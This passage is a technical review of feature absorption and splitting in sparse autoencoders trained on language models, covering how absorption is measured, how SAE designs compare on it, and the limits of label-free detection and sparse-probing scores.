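Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. It varied a lot between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. The researchers also trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. Absorption occurred in these too, so it isn't limited to Gemma 2 or to the JumpReLU design of Gemma Scope. They trained too few of these SAEs to rank the designs by absorption rate.

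Absorption helps explain why the main latents in sparse SAEs have high precision and low recall. A main latent that does not fire on "short" loses recall but not precision. As L0 rises, the pattern reverses. On average, F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25.

The researchers warn against treating these ranges as optimal, because the best L0 depends on the letter. The sparsest SAEs had the highest F1 for rare letters such as Z, while the best L0 for some other letters was around 30 to 50. Adjusting L0 mostly trades one kind of error for the other, so it doesn't close the gap with the dense probe.

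The absorption rate has to be read alongside precision. A latent that was active on every token in the vocabulary would miss no positives, so its absorption rate would be zero, but it would be useless as a detector. Some of the fall in absorption at high L0 could come from main latents that are active on almost everything. The rate alone doesn't distinguish these from clean general latents.

Absorption may also make it harder to edit a model. In another experiment, the researchers tried to change the first letter that Gemma 2 named by setting the original letter's latent to zero and a new letter's latent to its average value. This worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000, and best at an L0 of 75 to 150. In layers 7 to 9, the best SAEs could often replace the letter, but the averages hid large differences between tokens, with some changing completely and others not at all. Word-specific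 latents that still carried the original letter on some tokens would produce this pattern, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

### Where the ablation test fails

The absorption rate can't be used beyond layer 17 of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The model predicts the letter several tokens after the word, so it has to move information from the word to the end of the prompt. Swapping activations between prompts showed that this happens at around layer 18. After that, removing a latent at the word has almost no effect on the answer, because the information has already been moved. The measured rate would fall towards zero even if absorption still occurred in the SAEs for those layers, as Chanin and colleagues believe it does.

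Even in earlier layers, the rate is probably too low. It counts a token only if one latent has a much larger effect than all the others, so it excludes cases where two or three latents share the letter's direction. It also requires every main latent to be inactive, so it misses partial absorption, in which the main latent stays weakly active.

Chanin and colleagues accepted these omissions because they wanted to establish that absorption exists, which requires clear cases more than a complete count. For other purposes, they suggest measuring how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes instead of ablating the latent, counting cases where several latents absorb the feature together, and allowing the main latents to be weakly active. They don't claim that a measure of partial absorption is always better. For judging whether a latent works as a detector, a complete failure to activate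 is more relevant, since a weak activation can still be enough for detection.

### Measuring shares of the probe direction

Karvonen and colleagues adopted all three changes in SAEBench, partly because they had seen many cases of shared and partial absorption by hand. Let $p$ be the dense probe's direction, scaled to length one. If latent $i$ has the value $z_i$ and the decoder direction $d_i$, its contribution to the letter is

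$$c_i = z_i \,(d_i \cdot p) .$$

Let $M$ be the sum of these contributions over the main latents, and $A$ the sum over the latents that count as absorbing. The score for a token with activation $a$ is

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M} ,$$

provided that the dense probe classifies the token correctly and that the main latents contribute less of the letter's direction than the activation contains, $M < a \cdot p$. Otherwise the score is zero. The SAE's overall score is the average over all test tokens that the dense probe classifies correctly. The suite displays one minus this average, so that higher values are better, which is easy to misread when comparing its plots with those of Chanin and colleagues.

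The formula also has optional thresholds for an absorbing latent's cosine similarity to the probe and for the share of the activation's letter direction that the absorbing latents must supply, as well as an optional limit on the number of absorbing latents. The published settings turn all of these off, so any active latent outside the main set counts as absorbing if its contribution is positive, however small.

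The following constructed cases show what this means. Each activation contains one unit of the letter's direction.

| Constructed token | Main latents, $M$ | Positive contributions from others, $A$ | Counted by the absorption rate? | SAEBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main latent supplies everything | 1.00 | 0 | no | 0 |
| Partial absorption, as in the toy experiment | 0.22 | 0.78 | no | 0.78 |
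| One latent has absorbed the letter | 0 | 1.00 | yes | 1.00 |
| Main latent silent, almost nothing replaces it | 0 | 0.05 | no | 1.00 |
| Main latent intact, many stray contributions | 0.97 | 0.34 | no | 0.26 |

The second row shows the advantage of the SAEBench score, which captures most of an absorption that the ablation measure misses. But in the fourth row, the SAE has lost most of the letter's direction, and the token still gets the maximum score. When the main latents are inactive, $M$ is zero and the score is 1 for any positive $A$. The score therefore can't distinguish absorption from the "one latent with gaps" case described earlier, unless no other active latent has a positive contribution, which is unlikely.

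In the last row, 40 unrelated latents each contribute a little by chance, 21 positively and 19 negatively. Their contributions nearly cancel in the reconstruction, but the formula adds only the positive ones. This sum would tend to grow with more active latents, so it could inflate scores at high L0. Karvonen and colleagues found the opposite trend, with less absorption at higher L0, so chance contributions can't explain their result. Still, a score above zero doesn't prove that any latent has absorbed the letter, and comparisons are safest between SAEs with a similar L0. Someone studying a single SAE could also set the thresholds above zero and see how much the score changes.

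The SAEBench score works at every layer because it doesn't depend on when the model moves the letter to the end of the prompt. It also avoids the extra computation of ablation and doesn't require the model to answer in a single token. For an SAE with about 16,000 latents, the test still takes 26 minutes on one consumer graphics card, after 33 minutes of setup that can be reused for several SAEs. The suite's sparse-probing test takes 3 minutes, after 15 minutes of setup.

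The SAEBench score gains these advantages by giving up causal evidence. A contribution along the probe's direction shows that the SAE's reconstruction contains something the probe would classify as the letter, but not that the model uses it. In late layers, the model may no longer use the letter at that token. The two measures also have different units. An absorption rate of 0.2 means that one fifth of the tokens passed a strict test, while an SAEBench score of 0.2 could mean that other latents supplied about 20% of the direction on every token.

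### When an absorbing latent counts as a split

Both measures first use a k-sparse probe to identify the main latents, but the probe can't distinguish a split from a large absorbed child. If adding a child latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, the procedure counts it as a main latent. The tokens on which it is active then no longer count as missed, so they are left out of the absorption count.

Suppose that 1,000 tokens start with S and one latent is active on 800 of them. A second latent, for words that begin with "st", has absorbed the S direction on another 80. Another 24 latents absorb it on the remaining 120 tokens, five each. No latent has false positives, the dense probe is always right, and every missed token passes the ablation test. Adding the "st" latent to the first raises F1 by 0.047. This exceeds the usual threshold of 0.03, so the "st" latent counts as a main latent and the absorption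 rate is 12%. With a threshold of 0.05, it counts as an absorbing latent and the rate is 20%.

Both thresholds are in the range Chanin and colleagues consider suitable for detecting splits, and the SAE is the same in both cases. The SAEBench score changes similarly, because the contribution of the "st" latent moves from $A$ to $M$. A low absorption figure may therefore mean either that the SAE has little absorption or that its absorbing latents are large enough to count as splits.

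No threshold solves this problem, because the step in F1 measures how many positives a latent adds, and a child can be of any size. A partial remedy is to calculate absorption twice, once with all the main latents and once with only the first. The decision about splits hardly matters if the two results are close, but if they are far apart, someone has to look at what activates the additional latents. For L, the second latent responds to capital letters, a natural half of the concept, so it belongs among the main latents. A latent for "st" is harder to place, because "st" words are also a recognisable part of the S words. Whether it counts as a piece or an exception depends partly on what the analyst wanted the S latent to do.

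### Comparing SAE designs

Karvonen and colleagues used their score to compare seven designs across more than 200 SAEs, all trained on the same data in the same order. On Gemma 2, the original ReLU design had the most absorption. Matryoshka SAEs had the least in the usual range of L0, from about 40 to 200, but at higher L0 they were often no better than other designs. Absorption increased with width for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, it also increased as width grew from 16,000 to one million latents.

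Good reconstruction did not guarantee low absorption. Gated SAEs, which use a separate part of the encoder to decide which latents are active, preserved the model's predictions better than SAEs trained with a penalty called p-annealing, but they consistently had more absorption. Someone who chose an SAE only by its reconstruction error could easily end up with one whose main latents are less reliable.

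*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives figures for one such comparison. Both SAEs decompose layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and have 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Average latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance in activations explained | 70% | 72% |

The smallest of the Matryoshka SAE's five nested dictionaries has 2,048 latents. If that dictionary contains a general S latent but no "short" latent, it must use the S latent to reconstruct "short" or leave out the S direction, so silencing the S latent on "short" would increase the loss. The Matryoshka design makes reconstruction slightly worse and increases training time by about 50%.

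Counting absorbing latents as splits is unlikely to explain the large difference in absorption. The BatchTopK SAE had three main latents per letter, so more of its absorbing latents could have been left out of the count, which would make its absorption look lower. However, the figure of 0.49 doesn't necessarily mean the main latents were inactive on half of the tokens. The Matryoshka paper used SAEBench and describes the measure in terms of latents that fail to activate, but it doesn't specify whether the figure is a share of tokens or an average share of the probe direction.

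The paper's other experiments show that the benefit depends on how strongly training favours the small dictionaries. When the researchers gave these less weight in the loss, the model's predictions from the reconstruction became about as good as with BatchTopK, but absorption increased. Using three nested dictionaries instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly more than five did, but the model's predictions became considerably worse, and a language model described the latents considerably less well.

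Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the network directly. Their SAE arranges latents in levels and assigns each one a parent at a lower level or an imaginary root that is always available. A latent with a real parent can be active only when the parent is:

$$z_i^* = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if the parent is the root or is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

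In absorption, the "short" latent is active while the S latent is inactive. This could not happen if the S latent were its parent. Training also requires the lower levels to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as in a Matryoshka SAE, and periodically moves latents that are never active to new parents. But this does not guarantee that "short" will be assigned to S, and under a different parent or directly under the root, it could still absorb the S direction.

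The researchers tested Tree SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs had about as little splitting and absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and both did better than TopK SAEs. A fourth design, which uses matching pursuit to select latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but did worse than TopK on both measures. With about 6,000 latents, Tree SAEs had less splitting and absorption than Matryoshka SAEs, but at about 49,000 the two were roughly equal. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. Their main drawback is that they have more latents that are never active.

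So on these measures, Cao and colleagues' design mostly improves on TopK, and it scores about the same as Matryoshka at larger widths. The small size of the language model is another reason for caution. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated their tests on Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, the scores that depend on labelled concepts, including absorption, followed substantially different patterns from those on Gemma 2. They suspect that small models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly. A test for missing first letters is hard to interpret if the model itself barely represents them.

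### Testing other families of concepts

Absorption should occur wherever one concept implies another. Karvonen and colleagues give the examples of "pig" and "mammal", "red" and "colour", and "India" and "Asia". Researchers could use the same procedure as for letters. They would list the members of a family, train a dense probe for the general concept, find the main latents and look for members on which they fail to activate. An SAE design that does well on first letters might do worse on such families, since spelling is an unusual property and designers can tune for it.

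By tracing latents between SAEs of different widths, the Matryoshka researchers found a real example outside spelling, in a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on words associated with girls and women, such as "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", but a latent for that name did. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent active on such words while also having separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue". The example illustrates the pattern convincingly but does not measure how often it occurs.

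Absorption is harder to measure for families of words than for first letters. Thousands of tokens start with S, but a family such as mammals may have only a few hundred common names. A dense probe with 2,304 weights can usually separate such a small set of training examples from the rest, even if the model has no general direction for mammals. The test must therefore use mammals that were absent from the probe's training data. Otherwise the probe may have only memorized a list of animals. In that case, a latent that seems to miss "pig" has only failed to match a direction that the model doesn't have.

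The ablation measure also needs a question whose one-word answer depends on the general concept. "What is the first letter?" works because the model has to produce S. Asking whether a pig is a mammal requires only "yes" or "no", and the model might answer using information specific to pigs. The SAEBench score doesn't need such a question, but it also doesn't show that the model uses the "mammal" direction.

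Gender labels are also less certain than first-letter labels, because a name like "Sam" can belong to a girl in one story and a boy in another, while a token's first letter is always the same. If a latent for female names doesn't activate on "Sam", that is an error only when Sam is a girl, so a list of names isn't enough to score the latent.

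## What can be established without labels

Fitting a k-sparse probe requires labels, because a classifier needs something to predict. This leaves open whether some other method could detect absorption from the activations alone. No method could if a latent's failure to activate is an error only relative to a concept that someone says is present. Karvonen and colleagues describe absorption as an SAE learning one latent for A and another for "B except A", where A implies B. If the model itself represents "B except A", the second latent makes no error by staying inactive when A is present.

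### Two accounts of the same activations

An argument using the simplest toy data for absorption supports the stronger claim. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors. The activation is $f_1$ with probability 0.20, $f_1+f_2$ with probability 0.05, and zero otherwise.

Suppose a model has a parent feature $f_1$, present 25% of the time, and a child feature $f_2$, present 5% of the time and never without the parent. Two features that never occur together, $g_1=f_1$ and $g_2=f_1+f_2$, present 20% and 5% of the time, would give the same activations with the same probabilities. Collecting more of this data would therefore not help to determine which pair of features the model has.

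The fully absorbed dictionary has encoder rows $f_1-f_2$ and $f_2$, and decoder columns $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$. The table shows how each account judges it.

| Activation | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Parent and child | Exclusive features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1 | 0 | both latents correct | both latents correct |
| $f_1+f_2$ | 0 | 1 | latent 1 wrongly silent | both latents correct |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | both latents correct | both latents correct |

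If the features are exclusive, the absorbed dictionary is correct, and the dictionary without absorption is wrong because its first latent is active on $f_1+f_2$, where $g_1$ is absent.

Mutually exclusive features are ordinary, even if they seem contrived in the case of "starts with S" and "short". For example, the directions for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" probably overlap, since it is useful for a model to treat the two words similarly, but nobody would count it as an error if a "Tuesday" latent didn't activate on "Wednesday".

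Choosing an account requires a further assumption. If features must be orthogonal, the parent and child are the right choice, because $g_1$ and $g_2$ are only 45 degrees apart. If the sparsest description is the true one, the exclusive features are the right choice, because 0.25 of them are present on average, compared with 0.30 for the parent and child. If features must be independent, neither account is right, because the parent and child occur together too often and the exclusive features too rarely. None of these assumptions is safe for a language model. Under superposition many features overlap, and preferring the sparsest description causes absorption.

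Peng and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a sparse description of a model's activations is unique, so no other equally efficient dictionary could reproduce them. One condition is that the features occur in enough combinations and strengths. For any set of $K$ features, where $K$ is the maximum number one input can have, the activations built from that set must not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. The toy activations don't meet this condition because they all lie on two lines, one through $f_1$ and one through $f_1+f_2$. If the strengths of the parent and child varied independently, the activations would fill part of a plane, and two exclusive features could no longer reproduce them.

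For hierarchies, where a child never occurs without its parent, the same paper uses a different argument. Let $z_p$ and $z_c$ be the strengths of the parent and child, and $a_p$ and $a_c$ their directions. Then for any number $\lambda$,

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p) .$$

When $\lambda$ is zero or positive, the rewritten features are present on exactly the same inputs as the originals, so the ambiguity affects the directions but not the pattern of activity. Absorption corresponds to a negative $\lambda$. For example, if the parent and child have equal strengths and $\lambda=-1$, the parent's coefficient is zero whenever the child is present. Peng and colleagues' assumption that a child can be stronger than its parent rules out negative values. This assumption is reasonable, but it concerns the strengths of features that nobody observes directly.

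Evidence about which directions later layers respond to can also help. A later layer that responds to the component along $f_1$ responds equally to $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$, as one would expect if the model had a parent feature. A layer that responds to the component along $f_1-f_2$ distinguishes them. A model could easily contain both, so a researcher has to decide which computation matters. For "short", Chanin and colleagues chose the task of naming the first letter, and found that the S direction within the "short" latent was responsible for the answer. This is good evidence for a parent feature, but to get it they had to specify a behaviour and know the correct letter, which is a label.

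A dense probe can't show which account is correct. If the label is positive for both $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$, a probe with weights $f_1$ and a cut-off of 0.5 classifies every activation correctly under either account. Its success confirms that the activation contains the information, but not that the model has a single feature for the concept. Shi and colleagues therefore put a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about features. If the probe fails, the model may not represent the concept at all, so it would be premature to attribute the latent's failure to activate to absorption.

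### Why the usual measures miss the gap

Both toy dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but the absorbed one is sparser, so ranking them by reconstruction error and sparsity would favor it despite its gap. The same can happen with real SAEs, as with the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs compared earlier.

Top-activating examples test a latent's precision but not its recall. A list of texts that activate the S latent cannot include "short", however long the list is, because the latent doesn't activate on that word. Chanin and colleagues say this latent gives "a false sense of understanding".

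Automated interpretability scores are a little better in principle. Typically, one language model writes a description from activating examples, and another uses it to predict the latent's activity on new text, including text where the latent is inactive. But if a word makes up one token in 10,000, a test on a few thousand random tokens will probably not contain it.

### Clues in the weights

Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption might be detectable from the difference between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. In the toy data, the main latent's encoder is $f_1-f_2$ and its decoder is $f_1$, so their cosine similarity is 0.71. The similarity for the child's latent is also 0.71. If the main latent failed to fire on $n$ children with orthogonal directions, its similarity would be $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, or about 0.30 for ten children. A main latent that fails on many children could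 therefore stand out by its low similarity.

In real SAEs, though, low similarity is common. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports averages of about 0.8 for most layers of the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, about 0.55 for early layers, and much lower averages for a collection of SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B. A similarity of 0.71 would be unremarkable in either collection. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge that asymmetry can have other causes. Superposition is a likely one, since even without any hierarchy an encoder may need to tilt away from overlapping features to avoid responding to them.

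Absorbing latents may be nearly impossible to find this way. The "short" latent's decoder has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe. If its encoder differed from its decoder only by lacking that component, the two would still have a similarity of 0.99. A more promising approach would be to start from a suspected main latent and look for latents whose encoders point most strongly against its encoder, as the child's does in the toy data. Someone would still have to decide whether the main latent should be active on the examples that activate the candidates.

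Another way to use the weights is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first, so that it breaks latents into smaller parts. Chanin and colleagues describe work by Bussmann and others in which a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Chanin's group hopes that extending this method could solve or reduce absorption.

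A "starts with E" component inside the "Einstein" latent is worth investigating. If the general latent for E doesn't activate on "Einstein", the pattern matches absorption, but the decomposition doesn't show that this inactivity is an error. In the toy data, the meta-SAE would receive the directions $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$. It could keep them as two units or break them into a shared part and a remainder. The meta-SAE has its own sparsity setting, so the same choice between the two accounts arises when interpreting its output.

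### Clues in joint activity

If "short" implies "starts with S", a latent for "short" should be active only when the S latent is. One can check such implications between latents without naming either concept. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, did this for SAEs trained on image representations. For a parent latent $p$ and a child latent $c$, their implication score is

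$$P(p \text{ is active} \mid c \text{ is active}) .$$

In the toy data, the score is 1 for the clean dictionary and 0 for the absorbed one. But computing it requires knowing which latents form a pair. Grandien and colleagues built their graph of parents and children from the same conditional probabilities and kept only the pairs above a threshold. A fully absorbed child never occurs with its parent's latent, so the graph doesn't link them and the pair can't lower the average score. One SAE design, which discourages similar latents from being active together, produced an empty graph on one set of images.

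Their other scores are more informative about weak activity. One takes the inputs where both latents are active and measures how often the parent is at least as strong as the child. Another is the rank correlation between the strength of the parent and that of its strongest child, over inputs where at least one child is active. In the earlier toy example of partial absorption, the parent had a value of 0.22 and the child 1.27, so that example would count against the parent in the first score.

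Grandien and colleagues built the graphs from 500,000 images and scored them on another 500,000. About a third of the latents in a standard TopK SAE belonged to a graph, but the strengths of parents and children were largely inconsistent. Matryoshka designs mostly did better, though stronger children still tended to have weaker parents, which the researchers call soft absorption. Good joint activity does not guarantee a sensible hierarchy. An SAE with a built-in hierarchy had very regular joint activity, but its child latents often seemed more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning.

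Low scores are ambiguous too. As Grandien and colleagues point out, a model can reasonably assign higher confidence to a picture showing an egg than to it showing a chicken's egg. Their graphs also place angels among birds, and swimming pools and billiards tables under a shared "pool" latent. If the "pool" latent did not activate on some billiards tables, someone would have to specify what "pool" was supposed to mean before calling that a mistake.

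Peng and colleagues also used correlated activity to look for hierarchies in an SAE with 131,072 latents on the Gemini embedding model. They found 114,762 parent and child pairs, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Many broad latents therefore stay active alongside narrower ones, which counts against the idea that wide SAEs lose general latents everywhere. But this search has the same limitation. It misses narrow latents that fire in place of their parents, because the two are not positively correlated.

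Another method is to look for latents that are never active together but have overlapping decoder directions. This would probably fail for "short". If the two latents' decoders overlap only along the probe direction, their cosine similarity is about 0.12 × 0.6, or 0.07. In 2,304 dimensions, about four of 16,000 random directions would exceed that similarity with a given latent by chance, and real latents overlap far more than random directions do. Latents for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" would also pass the test.

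### Comparing one SAE with another

A second SAE can reveal cases the first one's latent misses, if the comparison uses the right kind of similarity. Peng and colleagues matched latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 70% of the latents in an SAE of width 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE they trained. Between SAEs trained on different data, 26% to 59% of latents matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't use sparsity.

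This is evidence that many latents are not just accidents of one training run, but it provides little evidence about gaps. At a width of 2,048, one latent for the prefix "a" missed most "ab" texts, yet its decoder direction was still mostly the general "a" direction, with a coefficient of 0.92. Matching by decoder direction would count it as the same latent and overlook most of what had changed.

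*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and perfectly matching activity, even in SAEs that reconstruct every activation exactly. Whether two latents are the same therefore depends on whether one compares their directions or their activity.

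Their own method compares whole dictionaries. It weights each latent by its average squared value, then redistributes the weights of one SAE to match those of the other with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for moving weight between two latents is smaller the more similar their activity is. The result, called a transport plan, shows how much of each latent's weight went to each latent in the other SAE.

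In the toy data, with decoder columns of length one, the clean SAE's latents have weights of 0.25 and 0.05, and the absorbed SAE's have weights of 0.20 and 0.10. The best plan moves one fifth of the clean parent latent's weight to the absorbing latent, which is exactly the share of cases the parent lost. Suvorikova and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for an idealised model with two latents on each side. They caution that the interpretation depends on this restricted setting. In a full dictionary, the same weight could go to any of thousands of latents.

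Even in that setting, the plan shows only that the two SAEs divide the cases differently. If the features are exclusive, the same plan describes one correct dictionary and one whose first latent is too broad. The label "absorbed" depends on deciding beforehand which SAE to trust.

They also consider a causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when each latent is removed. This comparison uses no labels, but it can miss latents that the model uses in the same way. Where the output depends linearly on the activation, the size of the causal similarity can't exceed the similarity of the latents' activity. Latents that are never active together therefore score zero, even if both push the model towards answering S. Detecting what they have in common requires comparing their effects on different words, which means choosing which part of the output to look at.

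### Testing a latent on generated text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) present the most direct test without written labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They collect 15 text excerpts on which a latent is active, ask a language model to write 10 similar ones, and run the new texts through the SAE and the model it was trained on. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it is active.

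They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. From a sample of 10,000 latents, they kept the 2,061 that were common enough to supply examples and still mostly active on shortened excerpts, so the results may favour simpler latents. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they did not activate on at least half of the new cases. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

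Poorly written test texts could have produced the same result, so the researchers asked people to compare texts with a latent's real examples without knowing where the texts came from. People rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. This is convincing evidence that the failures were not just artefacts of the generated text. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider in all seven designs tested, as expected if absorption were a common cause of the failures.

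But low sensitivity doesn't identify the cause. Tian and colleagues treat absorption as one special case of low sensitivity, and the test doesn't check whether another latent carries the missing direction. The test can also miss small gaps. If a latent fails on 5% of the cases it should cover, and the ten new texts sample those cases evenly, there is a 60% chance that none of them falls in the gap, so a sensitivity of 1.0 for the S latent would not show that it is active on "short".

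The test handles clean splits well. If a latent is active only on lower-case l, all the examples will have a lower-case l, and the new texts probably will too. Because the examples define the concept, the latent's sensitivity will be high even though it is inactive on capital L. No one has to write a label, but the method still depends on a judgement, by a language model and then by people, about which texts are of the same kind.

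### How the label changes the result

In the Gemma Scope SAE described earlier, sparse probing with the label "starts with L" yields two main latents, one for upper-case L and one for lower-case l. The label "starts with a lower-case l" would presumably have yielded only one.

The choice of label also affects absorption. Suppose a test set has 600 tokens that start with a lower-case l and 400 that start with a capital L. One latent is active on all the capitalized tokens. Another is active on all the lower-case tokens except 30 occurrences of "like", which activate a separate latent that carries the L direction. No latent has false positives.

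| Label | F1 at k = 1 | Main latents at the 0.03 threshold | Positives they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with L, either case | 0.73 | 2 | 3% |
| Starts with a lower-case l | 0.97 | 1 | 5% |
| Starts with a lower-case l, except "like" | 1.00 | 1 | 0% |
| Starts with a capital L | 1.00 | 1 | 0% |

The SAE is the same in every row. The third label removes the error because its concept includes the exception. One could do this for any latent by defining the concept as "whatever activates it", but then there could never be a gap between the concept and the latent. The concept therefore has to be defined independently of the latent.

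Most people would rightly reject the third label as arbitrary for spelling, because the model has to name the first letter of "like" just as it does for other words. It's harder to tell whether a label is arbitrary for a concept like deception. If a latent for deceptive statements doesn't activate on bluffs in a card game, people may disagree about whether it missed a case or drew a sensible boundary. Someone who wants to monitor a model for deception should decide whether such cases count before looking at the latent, because afterward it will be tempting to change the definition to fit the latent.

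### Labels from language models and dictionaries

Researchers can test far more concepts if a language model labels the examples. The risk of misleading results depends on where each concept's definition comes from. If the model labels new text using its own description of a latent, an error in the description looks like an error in the latent. For example, a latent that activates on commas but is described as "punctuation" would appear to miss every full stop.

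Tian and colleagues avoided descriptions for this reason. When they included automatically written descriptions in the prompt during early trials, the generated texts were less likely to activate the latent. They thought the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise. They point out that the problem is worse for SAEs than for neurons. A neuron is part of the language model, so a mismatch means the description is wrong. A latent is only an approximation, so the mismatch could come from either the description or the latent.

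It is safer for a person to define the concept first and use a language model only to apply the definition. Even then, rare concepts require very accurate labels. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 examples show the concept, and the model labels all of these correctly but also marks 1% of the rest as positive. This produces 1,990 positive labels, so a latent that is active on exactly the right 1,000 examples appears to have a recall of only 0.50. Requiring the dense probe to agree with each label should remove many random errors, but not systematic ones, because the probe learns those from the same labels. People therefore need to check a sample of the apparent misses by hand.

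Labels can also come from existing lexical databases such as WordNet, which arranges words by meaning. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used WordNet to find families such as fruit and its members. For each family in two layers of a small language model, they measured how much better the SAE's decoder directions matched the parent than the children on average. They settled on the method using one set of families and tested it on others. The differences between families followed the order their theory predicts, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 after controlling for family size. Randomly assembled families did not show this pattern.

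However, Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for nearly the opposite problem, in which the children collapse into a shared parent direction. In their model each child is the parent's direction plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$. If $n$ children are present and each active latent costs $\lambda$, representing them separately costs $\lambda n$. Using only the parent costs $\lambda + \alpha^2 n$, where the second term is the reconstruction error. The parent alone is cheaper when

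$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 n}{n-1} .$$

In this case the SAE loses "apple" and "banana" but keeps "fruit", whereas Chanin and colleagues describe a "fruit" latent that doesn't activate on apples. The study therefore doesn't confirm absorption in their sense. A label for "fruit" wouldn't reveal the loss of "apple", and a label for "apple" wouldn't reveal the gap in the "fruit" latent. The study also relies on labels, which WordNet's editors supplied.

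### Concepts nobody has thought to label

An important reason to use SAEs is that they might reveal concepts that nobody was looking for, such as base64 strings that decode to readable text. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The examples that activate a latent are enough to suggest the concept, but showing that the concept is absent when the latent is inactive requires examples collected in some other way.

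So researchers have to reverse the usual order. They find an interesting latent, write down what it seems to represent, and then collect new examples of that concept without using the latent to choose them. For base64, a short program could generate strings that decode to readable text and others that don't. With these labels, researchers can fit a sparse probe, look at the missed cases, and check whether other latents carry the direction in those cases. Latents with low sensitivity on generated text would be good ones to start with.

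This works only when the SAE has a recognisable latent. If a concept, such as the position of names in GPT-2 small, is scattered over many latents with no visible theme, someone reading their examples is unlikely to guess what they have in common. Makelov and colleagues could find these latents because they already knew which property to look for.

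## How reliable sparse-probing scores are

To count splits, people fit a k-sparse probe to one labelled concept and measure how much F1 rises with each added latent. To score a whole dictionary, they fit these probes for many concepts, average the accuracy at a small k such as 1 or 5, and treat a higher average as a sign of a better SAE. Most of the published evidence on reliability concerns dictionary scores, and only some of it applies to counting splits.

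### Splitting lowers a dictionary's score

Suppose a test set has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives. In a narrow dictionary, one latent is active on all the positives and nothing else, so accuracy at k = 1 is 1.00. In a wider dictionary, five latents are each active on a different 200 of the positives and nothing else. The best single latent classifies 1,200 of the 2,000 examples correctly, so accuracy is 0.60 at k = 1. It rises to 0.70 at k = 2 and reaches 1.00 at k = 5. A ranking at k = 1 would therefore place the wider dictionary far below the narrow one, even though none of the five latents is active on a negative.

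Real dictionaries show this pattern on some concepts but not others. Chanin scored two Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B with both SAEBench's standard sparse-probing test and sae-probes, the later version with 113 datasets. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

| Latents | Standard, k = 1 | Standard, k = 5 | sae-probes, k = 1 | sae-probes, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
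| About 16,000 | 0.756 | 0.871 | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| About 65,000 | 0.722 | 0.852 | 0.763 | 0.800 |

On the standard test, the wider SAE scores 0.034 lower than the narrow one at k = 1 and 0.019 lower at k = 5. Either splitting or absorption would make the gap narrow like this. On sae-probes, the two SAEs score the same at k = 1. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), the study behind sae-probes, also found that width made little difference. One possible reason is that a wider SAE gains latents for concepts that the narrow one lacked, which would offset the loss from splitting. An SAE's average score therefore can't show how much its features have split.

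### Repeated runs on one dictionary

In his May 2026 audit of SAEBench, Chanin checked whether its measures gave the same result when repeated, whether they tracked true quality on synthetic data, and whether they could distinguish SAEs during training. For the first check, he ran each test five times on the 65,000-latent SAE above, changing only the random seed.

| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
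|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Standard, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
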